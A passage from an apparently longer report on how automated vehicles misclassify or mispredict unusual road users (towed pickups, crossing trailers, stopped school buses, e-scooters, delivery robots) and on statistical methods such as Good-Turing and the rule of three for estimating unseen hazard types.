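For a pickup at an angle of 15 degrees, the error after 20 metres is 5.2 metres, more than the width of a typical American traffic lane. The software might instead assume that a towed vehicle will soon swing back into line behind the tow truck. The leading end of the pickup was attached to the tow truck in the turning lane, so under either assumption the software would have predicted that the pickup would move left, out of the Waymo car's way. The car would then have had no reason to brake. Waymo has said only that its software mispredicted the pickup's motion, not which assumption was responsible.

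The second car repeated the error because it ran the same software and met the same arrangement. The tow truck had not stopped after the first contact, and that contact had not changed the software in other cars. Waymo informed the police that day but did not start installing a corrected version until 20 December. It finished updating the 444 affected vehicles on 12 January.

Two human drivers might have judged the pickup differently from each other, but cars running identical software tend to make the same mistake. Waymo described the arrangement as exceptionally rare, and its fleet had covered more than 10 million driverless miles by February 2024. This suggests that a car is unlikely to meet such a pickup, but the rarity doesn't make a collision less likely when one does. As a quicker safeguard, Waymo could have told every nearby car to keep away from that tow truck, even before it understood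 the fault. The company described no such warning in its account.

### Two trucks that Teslas failed to avoid

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver assistance system, so a crash can involve separate failures by the system and by the person supervising it.

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a semitrailer as the truck pulling it turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer at 74 mph, which sheared off the car's roof, and the driver died. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), neither the car's collision warning nor its automatic emergency braking activated.

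Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* reports the NTSB's finding that Tesla's system was not designed to, and could not, identify a truck crossing the car's path. A truck in the lane ahead normally shows its rear doors and moves in the same direction as the car, while a crossing trailer shows a long, flat side with open space beneath it. There is no evidence that Tesla's system gave the trailer any label, so the failure came earlier in the process than Cruise's, whose system detected the bus but mispredicted its movement.

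The driver did not brake or steer either, according to Habib's summary of NHTSA's inquiry, *Investigation PE 16-007*. The NTSB said the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also faulted Autopilot's design for allowing the driver to disengage from driving for long periods. An attentive driver might have avoided the crash, but the system still could not have identified the trailer. In March 2019, another Tesla struck a semitrailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

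There is less evidence about a crash in Taiwan on 1 June 2020, when a Tesla Model 3 drove into a box truck that had overturned on National Highway 1. The Drive's *Autopilot blamed for Tesla's crash into overturned truck* (2020) reported that the truck was lying across the two leftmost lanes. An Autoblog article in the AI Incident Database (2020) reported that the day was clear and sunny and that the car hit the top of the truck's box without slowing. From the road, that part of the truck would have looked like a large blank panel, with no wheels or rear lights in their usual places.

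The driver was unhurt and told emergency workers that Autopilot was on, according to Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020). Traffic cameras recorded another vehicle slowing down and going round the truck, so a driver who was watching the road could probably have done the same. The press accounts contain no data from the Tesla, so they don't show whether its software missed the truck, treated it as background, or detected it without braking. Even correctly labeling the truck a "vehicle" would have helped little if the software then expected it to continue along its lane, as Uber's software expected of vehicles in Tempe.

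### A school bus that has stopped

An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers approaching a stopped school bus with these signals on must stop and wait until they are off. The bus can be in the same place and look almost the same in both cases, so correctly labeling it "school bus" is not enough to determine whether an automated car may pass.

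In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles because cars had passed school buses illegally. The cars had stopped or were stopping for a bus, then moved off while its signals were still on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which included school buses. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

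On this account, the software wrongly put the rule for keeping out of the way ahead of the rule for waiting, but the cars did not mistake the school bus for something else. Waymo's update, installed between 5 and 17 November, reversed that order. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The fault does not explain every incident. In Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA describes this route in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which asks Waymo how its cars detect and classify stopped school buses. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (Korosec, 2025) reports Waymo's explanation that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign from where it was. Education Week (2026)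 reported that Atlanta's schools had also recorded violations since May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed.

### Violations after the update

Violations continued in Austin, where the school district had counted 23 by January 2026. In a statement included in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said that it had collected data on the district's buses in December, including their "light patterns and conditions", and that its performance had improved materially since the update. Assistant Chief Pickford of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "The Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

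One later violation depended on a person's mistake. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the opposite side of the road. The bus's signals were on, and the weather was clear. The car sent a question to a human remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account is preliminary and comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

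The car had identified a possible school bus and stopped for it, so this was not a simple failure of recognition. It may have sent the question to a remote assistant because it could not determine whether the signals were on, or because Waymo required a check before it moved. In the first case, better recognition of the lights might have made the question unnecessary. In the second, the remedy would be a better procedure for remote assistants, or a rule that one person's answer cannot override signals the car can detect.

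On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

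The query does not establish that the update failed, and most of the incidents could have come after the update even if the rate fell. Suppose the cars committed 12 violations in the two months before an update and 18 in the nine months after it. Then 60% of the violations would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate fell from six to two. Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation with the real figures, because the agency keeps the total confidential. A fair comparison would also need the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period.

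The count is also a poor measure of how well Waymo's cars recognise school buses, because it combines violations that may have had different causes, such as hidden signals, wrong predictions and bad advice from a remote assistant. It does show that correcting the order of two rules did not end the violations.

### Repairing one configuration at a time

The faults corrected in Cruise's bus recall and Waymo's towed-pickup recall each needed a very specific arrangement of vehicles to cause a crash. Correcting such faults is worthwhile, and Cruise's tests indicated that its crash would not recur. But engineers who work this way need an incident or a good guess to identify the next arrangement to work on.

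The number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of features used to describe a vehicle. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it is upright, under tow, partly hidden or showing a stop signal, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Many are impossible and most of the rest are harmless, but ten features are far too few to describe everything that can happen to a truck. Road conditions can also be unexpected. In May 2026 Waymo filed another recall because its cars might slow but not stop for flooded lanes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

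A more general fix would give greater weight to an object's measured movement than to the movement expected of its class, as with the wheelchair user who sets off backwards. The rear of the San Francisco bus was visibly slowing, and the pickup in Phoenix was keeping its angle instead of straightening out. Such a rule could have made the cars brake in both cases without referring to buses or tow trucks. But it would also make the cars more sensitive to measurement errors, so a brief false reading of another vehicle's speed could cause ghost braking. It would not help with a stopped school bus, which is stationary whether or not the law allows a car to pass.

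Software updates can also create faults. New releases introduced both Cruise's bus problem and the behaviour that Waymo blamed for its school-bus recall. Waymo had changed how its software predicted what other road users would do, which affected far more than school buses. Developers therefore have to retest situations that their cars already handled well, including long waits beside a bus with its stop arm out, each time they change how the software predicts movement.

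## E-scooters, delivery robots and other new road users

Rental companies began putting shared e-scooters on American streets in 2017, when Google's self-driving project had already been testing cars for years. Delivery robots spread later. Developers could not have collected examples of these machines when hardly anyone was using them. Until developers had such examples, a car's response to one of the machines depended on how its software classified the machine using existing classes.

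### The first e-scooter datasets

In *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes*, Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021) cited a medical-journal figure showing that annual hospital admissions linked to e-scooters in North America rose by 365% after e-scooter sharing took off in 2018. They observed that the best detectors of the time could find e-scooter riders but labelled them as pedestrians. The detector they used, YOLOv3, had learned 80 classes, including "person" but not "e-scooter rider".

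Apurv and colleagues added a second network that decides whether each person YOLOv3 detects is riding an e-scooter. Their software makes the box around the person three times as wide and a quarter taller, then passes the enlarged crop to this network. The footage came from a car with six cameras and included 83 encounters with riders, 12 of which the researchers kept for testing.

E-scooter riders appeared 171 times in the 276 test images. YOLOv3, which detects people, missed 31 of them. The second network, which classifies the people YOLOv3 detects, correctly identified 127 of the remaining 140 riders (91%) and labelled 13 as pedestrians. Most of the errors were therefore missed detections. YOLOv3 found 82% of the riders but only 63% of the other people in the images, perhaps because more of the others were far away.

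Riders partly hidden by parked cars or street furniture were much harder to identify. For *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (2022), Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues assembled 1,130 test images, 543 showing e-scooter riders and the rest pedestrians and cyclists, with between 0 and 99% of the person hidden. The 2021 method had an accuracy of 0.439 on these images. A new version, which enlarged the box further when its shape suggested that the person's legs were hidden, reached 0.599. Even that is low, since answering "not a rider" every time would have been right for 52% of the images. But the researchers had pasted many of the obstacles into pictures from the web and included people who were almost entirely hidden, so the scores do not measure how often a car would miss a rider in traffic.

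Developers probably began responding to e-scooters before the 2021 dataset, which came about four years after the first shared e-scooters. Gilroy and colleagues describe a system that university researchers built with the city of Santa Monica in 2018 to count people riding e-scooters on the pavement. The researchers trained it on their own images, so a city with a reason to detect e-scooters had a detector within about a year of the first shared ones. Companies developing automated cars may also have collected examples without publishing them.

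E-scooters now appear in general driving datasets and labelling guides, but under different classes. Waymo's guide counts their riders as pedestrians, while *MicroVision* (2026) gives them a class of their own. Official braking tests may not include e-scooters yet, since the UN emergency-braking rule covers cars, pedestrians and bicycles.

### A pedestrian's outline at a cyclist's speed

An e-scooter rider stands upright and the scooter occupies few pixels, so software can misclassify the rider as a pedestrian. Some e-scooters can reach 45 km/h, according to Gilroy and colleagues. If the software predicts the rider's movement from the class "pedestrian", it can be badly wrong about where the rider will be.

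Suppose a rider on a side street is 20 metres from the path of a car and approaching it at 25 km/h. The car is travelling at 50 km/h and is 40 metres from the point where their paths cross, so both will get there in about 2.9 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover only 4 metres in that time and still be 16 metres away, so software that assumes walking speed would predict no need to brake. The car needs about 14 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared, which leaves the software just under two seconds to correct its prediction and start braking.

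Lidar and radar can usually measure the rider's speed well within those two seconds, unless a parked van hides the rider. But even with a perfect speed measurement, software that classifies the rider as a pedestrian and expects pedestrians to stop at the kerb could be wrong. Someone walking can stop within a step, while a rider who brakes at 3 metres per second squared from 25 km/h needs 8 metres.

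The class can also interfere with tracking. Trackers commonly look for an object within the distance it could plausibly have moved since the last image. At ten images a second, a person running at 4 metres per second moves 40 centimetres between images, and the rider in the example moves 69. A tracker with a limit set for people on foot could lose the rider and start a new track, discarding the earlier positions that would have shown the rider's speed. Neither e-scooter study tested tracking or prediction, so how often this happens on the road is unknown.

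Developers may not need a separate e-scooter class to avoid these errors. Labeling riders as pedestrians, as Waymo does, can work if its prediction software relies on measured speed and allows for pedestrians who cannot stop quickly.

### The robot at the kerb

On the night of 27 December 2024, a Waymo car turning right in West Hollywood hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes video of the robot crossing the street, reaching the kerb, backing up a little and then heading for the ramp, when the car struck it. Waymo said that its system had correctly recognised the robot as an inanimate object, and that the car braked hard before hitting it at 4 mph. The car had no passenger, and neither machine was damaged.

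The person who posted the video said the robot had crossed on a red light, but the footage is unclear on this. Serve said a remote supervisor was controlling the robot, as was the company's practice at intersections. The supervisor may therefore have decided to reverse and turn the robot, and the car had no way to detect those decisions.

Classifying a delivery robot as an "inanimate object" is accurate and useful for estimating harm, because hitting an empty robot is less serious than hitting a child. But the class is almost no help in predicting movement, because it includes both litter bins, which stay where they are, and delivery robots, which can cross a road, stop, reverse and set off again. If Waymo's software predicted the same movement for the robot as for a bin, the class was a poor one for prediction.

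It is unclear whether the software did so. Cars and buses are inanimate too, and Waymo's system predicts their movement all the time, so the spokesperson may have been describing the robot for a journalist rather than naming a software class. The hard braking shows that the system responded to the robot at some stage. According to Waymo, the robot had paused at the kerb, then moved into the turning lane just as the car entered the intersection. A late change of direction could have caused the collision even if the car had a class for delivery robots. Waymo would have to publish the predicted paths to settle the question.

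A more useful class would be something like "small self-moving machine", and the driving system would assume that anything in it may start moving at any time. This class would cover the robot whether software or a remote supervisor was steering it.

### More robots and more incidents

Serve Robotics (2026) reported that an average of 792 of its robots made deliveries each day in the second quarter of 2026, up from 160 a year earlier. The 2026 figure includes indoor robots from a hospital-robot company that Serve had acquired, so the number on pavements grew by less. Kataria (2026) reported in *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million* that Serve was operating in 44 cities by the end of March. The daily average was slightly lower in the second quarter than in the first, and Serve cut its revenue forecast because orders through Uber Eats were falling.

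Robots can also move in ways that a car's software would not predict for people. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that in late August 2026 a deployment error made several robots from another company, Coco, change route at the same time and block a pavement. Pedestrians walking round such a cluster may step into the road.

A collision in Tallinn on 26 October 2026 shows that a robot with no one aboard can still be involved in serious harm. A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a crossing against a red light, and a city bus driver braked sharply. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship said the robot misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment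 of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

A person was driving the bus, but a driverless bus would face the same choice. If its software classed the robot as a pedestrian, the bus would brake as hard as it could. If the software identified the robot as empty, the bus might brake more gently to protect its standing passengers. That would be reasonable only if the software was almost certainly right that the small, low shape ahead was a robot and not a child.

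### What the law calls a delivery robot

Hart left doubtful cases under a legal rule to whoever had to apply it, but a legislature can also settle them by statute. Virginia passed the first American law on delivery robots in 2017, according to FindLaw. The Code of Virginia gives a robot on a pavement or crossing "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Pennsylvania went further and changed the definition of "pedestrian". According to the state transport department's *Personal Delivery Devices and Making Editorial Changes* (2021), a pedestrian is now someone on foot, a disabled person using a wheelchair or similar device, or "a personal delivery device".

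Other legislatures chose different wording, which changes what an automated car should do when it meets a robot. The table includes the provisions in Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025) and D.C. Code's *Operation of a personal delivery device*, along with Missouri's law as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The last column contains an interpretation of the wording.

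| Place | The robot's legal position | What a car should expect at a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Is a pedestrian by definition | To give way as it would to a person |
| Florida | Has "all the rights and duties applicable to a pedestrian", but must yield to pedestrians | To give way as it would to a person |
| Washington, DC | Has a pedestrian's rights of way, except that it "shall yield the right-of-way to traffic" | The robot to give way |
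| Missouri | Has "all the responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", with no rights mentioned in that clause | Unclear from that clause |

Pennsylvania's definition took effect on 30 January 2021. Suppose a developer there had promised to meet the sample pedestrian requirement and had defined "pedestrian" by state law. A system that reported every person and labelled delivery robots as "other" could have met the requirement on 29 January and failed it the next day, with no change to the software or the street.

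An object's legal class can also be misleading about how it moves. Pennsylvania classes delivery robots as pedestrians, but PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device* allows them to weigh up to 550 pounds empty and to travel at up to 25 mph on roads, in the same direction as the traffic. A perception system that predicted such a robot would walk across the lane would make the reverse of the error Uber's software made in Tempe. Conversely, Waymo's labelling guide classes e-scooter riders as pedestrians, but Pennsylvania's definition of a pedestrian does not mention e-scooters. Engineers would do better to record an object's legal status separately from how it moves and how much harm a collision would do.

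The new definition also has doubtful cases. It covers machines manufactured for transporting cargo or goods, which leaves out robots that patrol car parks or sweep pavements. Lawmakers would have to amend it again to include them.

### From first encounter to software release

Developers also have to amend their class lists after a new type appears. The process has six stages:

1. A car encounters the object and gives it an existing label, or none.
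2. Someone recognises that it is a new type and not an odd example of an old one.
3. Engineers define the class, and annotators label examples, including any in older recordings.
4. Engineers retrain the network.
5. Testers check the new class and also check that the system still handles everything it handled before.
6. The company installs the new software across its fleet.

Recognizing a new type of road user may take the longest, because a car that labels an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian and passes safely gives engineers no reason to look at the recording. Collisions attract attention much faster. Waymo finished correcting its software about a month after its cars hit the towed pickup in Phoenix, but a pickup is a familiar kind of vehicle, so Waymo probably did not have to define a class and collect examples from scratch.

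A simple formula estimates how often cars will meet the new object before they have software that recognises it:

> expected encounters = encounters per mile × fleet miles per day × days of delay

In a hypothetical example, a fleet of 1,000 cars drives 100 miles per car a day, or 100,000 miles in total. It meets a new kind of delivery robot once every 50,000 miles on average, and new software is released 90 days after the first encounter. The fleet would have about 2 encounters a day, or 180 before the release. If the old software responded dangerously in one encounter in a hundred, about two of the 180 would be dangerous.

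The formula assumes a constant encounter rate, but encounters become more frequent as a successful new product spreads. If the rate doubled every 30 days, the fleet would have 60 encounters in the first month, 120 in the second and 240 in the third, or 420 in total. Halving the delay to 45 days would then reduce the total to 120, a cut of more than 70%. Developers also cannot estimate the rate from their past mileage, because the robot was not on the road then.

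A larger fleet does not solve the problem. With 2,000 cars, the first encounter would come after about six hours on average instead of twelve, which hardly shortens a 90-day delay, and the number of encounters during the delay would double. More cars would collect training examples faster, but if engineers need 150 recorded encounters before they can retrain the network, and all of them must come from the driverless fleet, a fleet of any size will have at least 150 encounters with the old software.

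Developers can get below that number by finding examples elsewhere. They could borrow a robot from its manufacturer and film it on a closed course, as Google did with children in Halloween costumes, or generate images in a simulator. They could also send out a temporary rule while they prepare the new class, such as slowing down near any small moving object the system cannot identify.

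## Estimating how many object types remain unseen

Some object types missing from the class list are already on the roads, but a fleet's cars have not yet come across them. The fleet's records contain evidence about how many such types remain. If most unusual types in the records appear only once, new ones will probably keep turning up. If nearly every unusual type appears many times, the cars have probably met most of what they are likely to meet. Developers cannot, however, use past mileage to estimate how often their cars will meet a robot that nobody has built yet.

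### The chance that the next object is new

The missing mass is the probability that the next object is of a type not yet observed. I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, give it in this form:

> missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of encounters in the log. Suppose we remove one encounter and treat it as the next one after the rest. Its object is of a new type only if that type appears nowhere else in the log. If we do this for each encounter in turn, f₁ of the n removals produce a new type, so f₁/n estimates how often the next object will be of a new type.

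Suppose a fleet records 1,000,000 encounters, and reviewers find 120 types that appear exactly once. The estimated missing mass is 120/1,000,000, or 0.00012. About 480 of the next 4 million encounters should therefore involve types that were absent from the first million. Some of these encounters will repeat a type, so there will be fewer new types than encounters with them.

The estimate is slightly too high on average, but by no more than 1/n. The statistician Herbert Robbins proved in 1968 that its typical error (the root-mean-square error) is below 1/√n, however many types there are and however common each one is. For a million encounters this limit is 0.001, about eight times the estimate itself, so the guarantee is too weak to help here. A sharper approximation also uses f₂, the number of types seen exactly twice:

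> standard error ≈ √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n

If f₂ is 60, the standard error is about 0.0000155. The 95% range for the missing mass then runs from about 0.00009 to 0.00015, or 360 to 600 encounters in every 4 million. This approximation assumes that encounters are independent.

### From a probability to a number of types

A missing mass of 0.00012 could consist of 120 unseen types that each turn up once in a million encounters, or of 120,000 that each turn up once in a billion. The fleet would meet new types equally often at first in both cases, but engineers would have a thousand times as many left to discover in the second.

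The types seen twice give some information about which is closer to the truth. If each rare type turns up about once per million encounters, a log of a million should contain about half as many types seen twice as seen once. If each turns up once in a billion, the log should contain almost none seen twice. The statistician Anne Chao used this in 1984 to derive a lower bound, now known as Chao1:

> number of unseen types ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

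For the fleet in the example, this gives 120²/120, or at least 120 unseen types. The formula is right on average when all rare types are equally common, but its result is too low when some are much rarer than others, because the more common ones produce most of the double sightings.

The shortfall can be very large. Suppose the roads also contain 10,000 types that each turn up once in a billion encounters. About 10 of them would appear once in the log, and almost certainly none would appear twice. The estimated missing mass would correctly rise only from 0.00012 to 0.00013. Chao1 would rise from 120 to 141, while the true number of unseen types would rise from 120 to more than 10,000. The log therefore gives a much better estimate of how often the fleet will meet a new type than of how many unseen types exist.

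### When a particular object has never appeared

Sometimes developers can name the object that worries them, such as a sheet of ice sliding off the roof of the truck ahead. If their cars have never met one, f₁/n is no use for that type, but the absence still limits how common it can be. If the object appears at a rate of p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without meeting it is about e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, which gives the rule of three:

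> with 95% confidence, the rate is below about 3 / n

Suppose the cars have driven 30 million miles in winter without meeting falling ice. We can then be 95% confident that the rate of encounters is below one per 10 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving 100 miles each a day covers 36.5 million miles a year, so it could still meet falling ice three or four times a year. Lowering the upper limit on the rate to one per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without an encounter, which the fleet would need more than eight years to drive.

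The same arithmetic applies to crashes. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, advised testing for three to ten times the average distance between critical mishaps. If there is one mishap per 100 million miles, the upper end is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that aerospace researchers made such calculations almost 25 years before a well-known paper applied them to cars.

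### Heavy tails

Koopman, who has worked on automated-car safety for about 30 years, used two imaginary cases to explain why a billion test miles might achieve little. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, but the number of kinds of surprise differs. The last two rows of the table apply the formulas above to Koopman's figures.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
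| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds met in 1 billion test miles | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after engineers fix every kind they met | Very long | 1.01 million miles |
| Kinds met exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Kinds met exactly twice | Probably none | About 5 |

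If there are many kinds of surprise, a thousand repairs would increase the distance driven between surprises by only 1%. These surprises form a heavy tail, meaning that each kind is very rare but together they make up a large share of the risk. According to *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might then never make a vehicle acceptably safe.

The developers could tell which situation they were in from the number of kinds met exactly once, but not from the total number of surprises, which would be about 1,000 during testing in either case. If they met 990 kinds once in a billion miles, the Good-Turing estimate would correctly predict a new kind about every million miles. Chao1 would give about 98,000 unseen kinds, close to the true 99,000, because Koopman made every kind equally rare.

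Whether real roads resemble the second case is an empirical question, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives a reason to expect that they do, which is that rare problems often come from combinations of circumstances, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of circumstances. A commenter replied that real tails end somewhere, since an insurance company's losses cannot exceed the value of everything it insures. But a cap on the severity of events doesn't limit how many kinds of event there are.

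A better reply is that one repair can fix many kinds of surprise, whereas Koopman assumes in his example that each repair fixes only one. Software that brakes for anything solid in its lane handles mattresses, ladders and thousands of other objects without recognising any of them. The tail that matters for safety contains only the objects that such general rules do not cover.

### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448

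ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. A system may work as designed and still fail because its designers did not allow for some object or condition. The standard calls a circumstance that sets off such a failure a "triggering condition". It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises what the standard requires. Manufacturers must define how much risk is acceptable and, under clause 11, show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is within that limit. The recommended methods include exploring real roads and testing a fleet over a long period. After release, clause 13 requires manufacturers to monitor cars in the field and check whether their risk estimate was right.

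An annex gives a formula for how far to drive:

> test distance = −ln(α) / A

A is the highest acceptable rate of the hazardous event, and α is the accepted chance of passing a system whose rate is higher. When α is 5%, the formula is the rule of three. The annex applies it to unjustified braking by emergency braking systems, and bases the acceptable rate on the average distance between rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If that distance were 2 million kilometres, a car would have to drive about 6 million kilometres without a single unjustified braking. A car that brakes unjustifiably even once fails, and its developers may not simply extend the test, because that would raise the chance of passing an unsafe system.

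This kind of test has an advantage over counting object types because it counts dangerous behaviour, whatever the cause, and so needs no class list. Completing the distance shows that known and unknown triggers together produce the behaviour at an acceptable rate. However, the formula assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate, and the test routes must contain the conditions that customers will meet.

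The distances also become impractical for driverless cars, where the acceptable rate of serious harm is very low. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways of reducing them, including simulation and routes chosen for their many hazards. They found that every method had gaps or other substantial weaknesses and that none could fully replace road testing. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), finding enough of the unknown hazards may be too expensive if the distribution of triggering conditions has a heavy tail.

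Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that the clauses of ISO 21448 they examined do not oblige manufacturers to calculate any of this, so a manufacturer may evaluate every risk in words. The standard also never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several of its other definitions rely on the term. These gaps matter because German rules accept compliance with ISO 21448 as proof that a safety assessment is state of the art. Putze and colleagues propose a more careful formula, which adds up the risks from each combination of trigger, behaviour and hazardous event. But it assumes that harm occurs only through combinations that somebody has already identified, so it leaves out the unknown ones.

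### What researchers have found in driving data

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, asked how much data developers need before they can call a list of traffic scenarios complete. They used a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second scenes from drone recordings of German motorways into 64, 128 or 253 categories. Each scene had up to nine vehicles. They then added one imaginary category with a chosen frequency and simulated drawing scenes at random until every category had appeared. The table gives the number of scenes needed for 95% confidence, with the rule of three added for comparison.

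| Frequency of the imaginary category | Rule of three | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

When the imaginary category is the rarest, the results stay close to the rule of three and the number of other categories hardly matters. That number matters a great deal when the imaginary category has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, probably because the longer lists contain categories with only one or two scenes, which are rarer than that. A category with one scene in 9,841 needs about 29,500 draws. By this test, the 9,841 scenes are complete down to a frequency of 1 in 1,000 if the network sorts them into 64 categories, but incomplete if it sorts them into 128.

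Roßberg and colleagues call their figures approximations because they ran far fewer simulations than their method requires. They also selected scenes so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping were about equally common, which means the frequencies are not those of real traffic. Adding only one imaginary category is also optimistic, because if there were 100 unseen categories of that frequency, a sample with a 95% chance of including each of them would still miss about five. The data describe how vehicles move, so they cannot be used to identify a new type of object.

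A dataset can also be complete in the less useful sense that its scenarios cover everything in the recordings. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) distinguishes this from covering everything relevant in the operational design domain. Developers can check the first kind of coverage by studying their recordings more closely, but the second depends on what the cars never recorded.

Another approach is to look for failures that known causes do not explain. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a statistical model of how known conditions affect perception errors. Experts examined the scenes where tests showed that the model fitted badly, about 3% of the test data. Adding traffic density to the model as a cause of missed detections reduced the number of scenes to examine by about a quarter, and adding occlusion,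 where one object hides another, reduced it by about half. These reductions measure how much of the unexplained error a new condition accounts for, which is more directly useful than a count of conditions.

In *Systematizing the Unusual*, Czarnecki (2026) tried to list road hazards both in advance and from recordings. Czarnecki first combined words such as "exploding" and "unsecured" with parts of the road environment such as "manhole" and "cargo", with help from the language models GPT-4 and GPT-5, and produced about 100 hazardous conditions. Czarnecki then searched for and studied recordings, mostly from the United States and Canada, and brought the total to 347, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images.

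About 70% of the catalogue therefore came from real events that a systematic attempt to imagine conditions in advance had missed. A longer attempt might have found more of them, but Czarnecki expects the catalogue to remain incomplete. The catalogue cannot be used for a Good-Turing estimate, because people share videos of unusual events much more often than of ordinary ones. Rarity also varies by place. For example, New York City's fire department sent crews to nearly 4,000 exploding manholes between 2009 and 2018.

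### How the counting rule changes the estimate

Before reviewers can count types seen once, they need a rule for deciding when two objects are of the same type. Suppose the 120 types in the constructed example include 40 unusual devices that people ride, each seen once. A reviewer who treats them all as one type will count one type with 40 sightings and 80 types seen once. Another reviewer might divide bicycles by what they carry and find 200 more types seen once. Every row of the table uses the same recordings.

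| Counting rule | Types seen once | Missing mass | Expected encounters with new types in 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is an "object" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unusual ridden devices form one type | 80 | 0.00008 | 320 |
| Original rule | 120 | 0.00012 | 480 |
| Bicycles divided by what they carry | 320 | 0.00032 | 1,280 |
| Every individual thing is its own type | 1,000,000 | 1 | 4,000,000 |

Pal and colleagues found the same effect in data from wearable movement sensors. They divided 1,533 short recordings of two people into 14 activities, then into 44 and 78 finer states by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. Each further division increased the estimated share of situations with too little data. With still finer states, about 95% of the probability belonged to states seen fewer than five times, and the figure was similar for 275 hospital admissions. However, they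 calculated these results from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to states that never appeared, so the results show the effect of splitting categories but do not test the Good-Turing estimate.

Open texture affects the statistics through the rule for counting types. A reviewer who has seen one person on motorised skates and another on a motorised skateboard has to decide whether they belong to the same type. If neither usage nor the labelling guide settles the question, competent reviewers can disagree, and f₁ has no single correct value.

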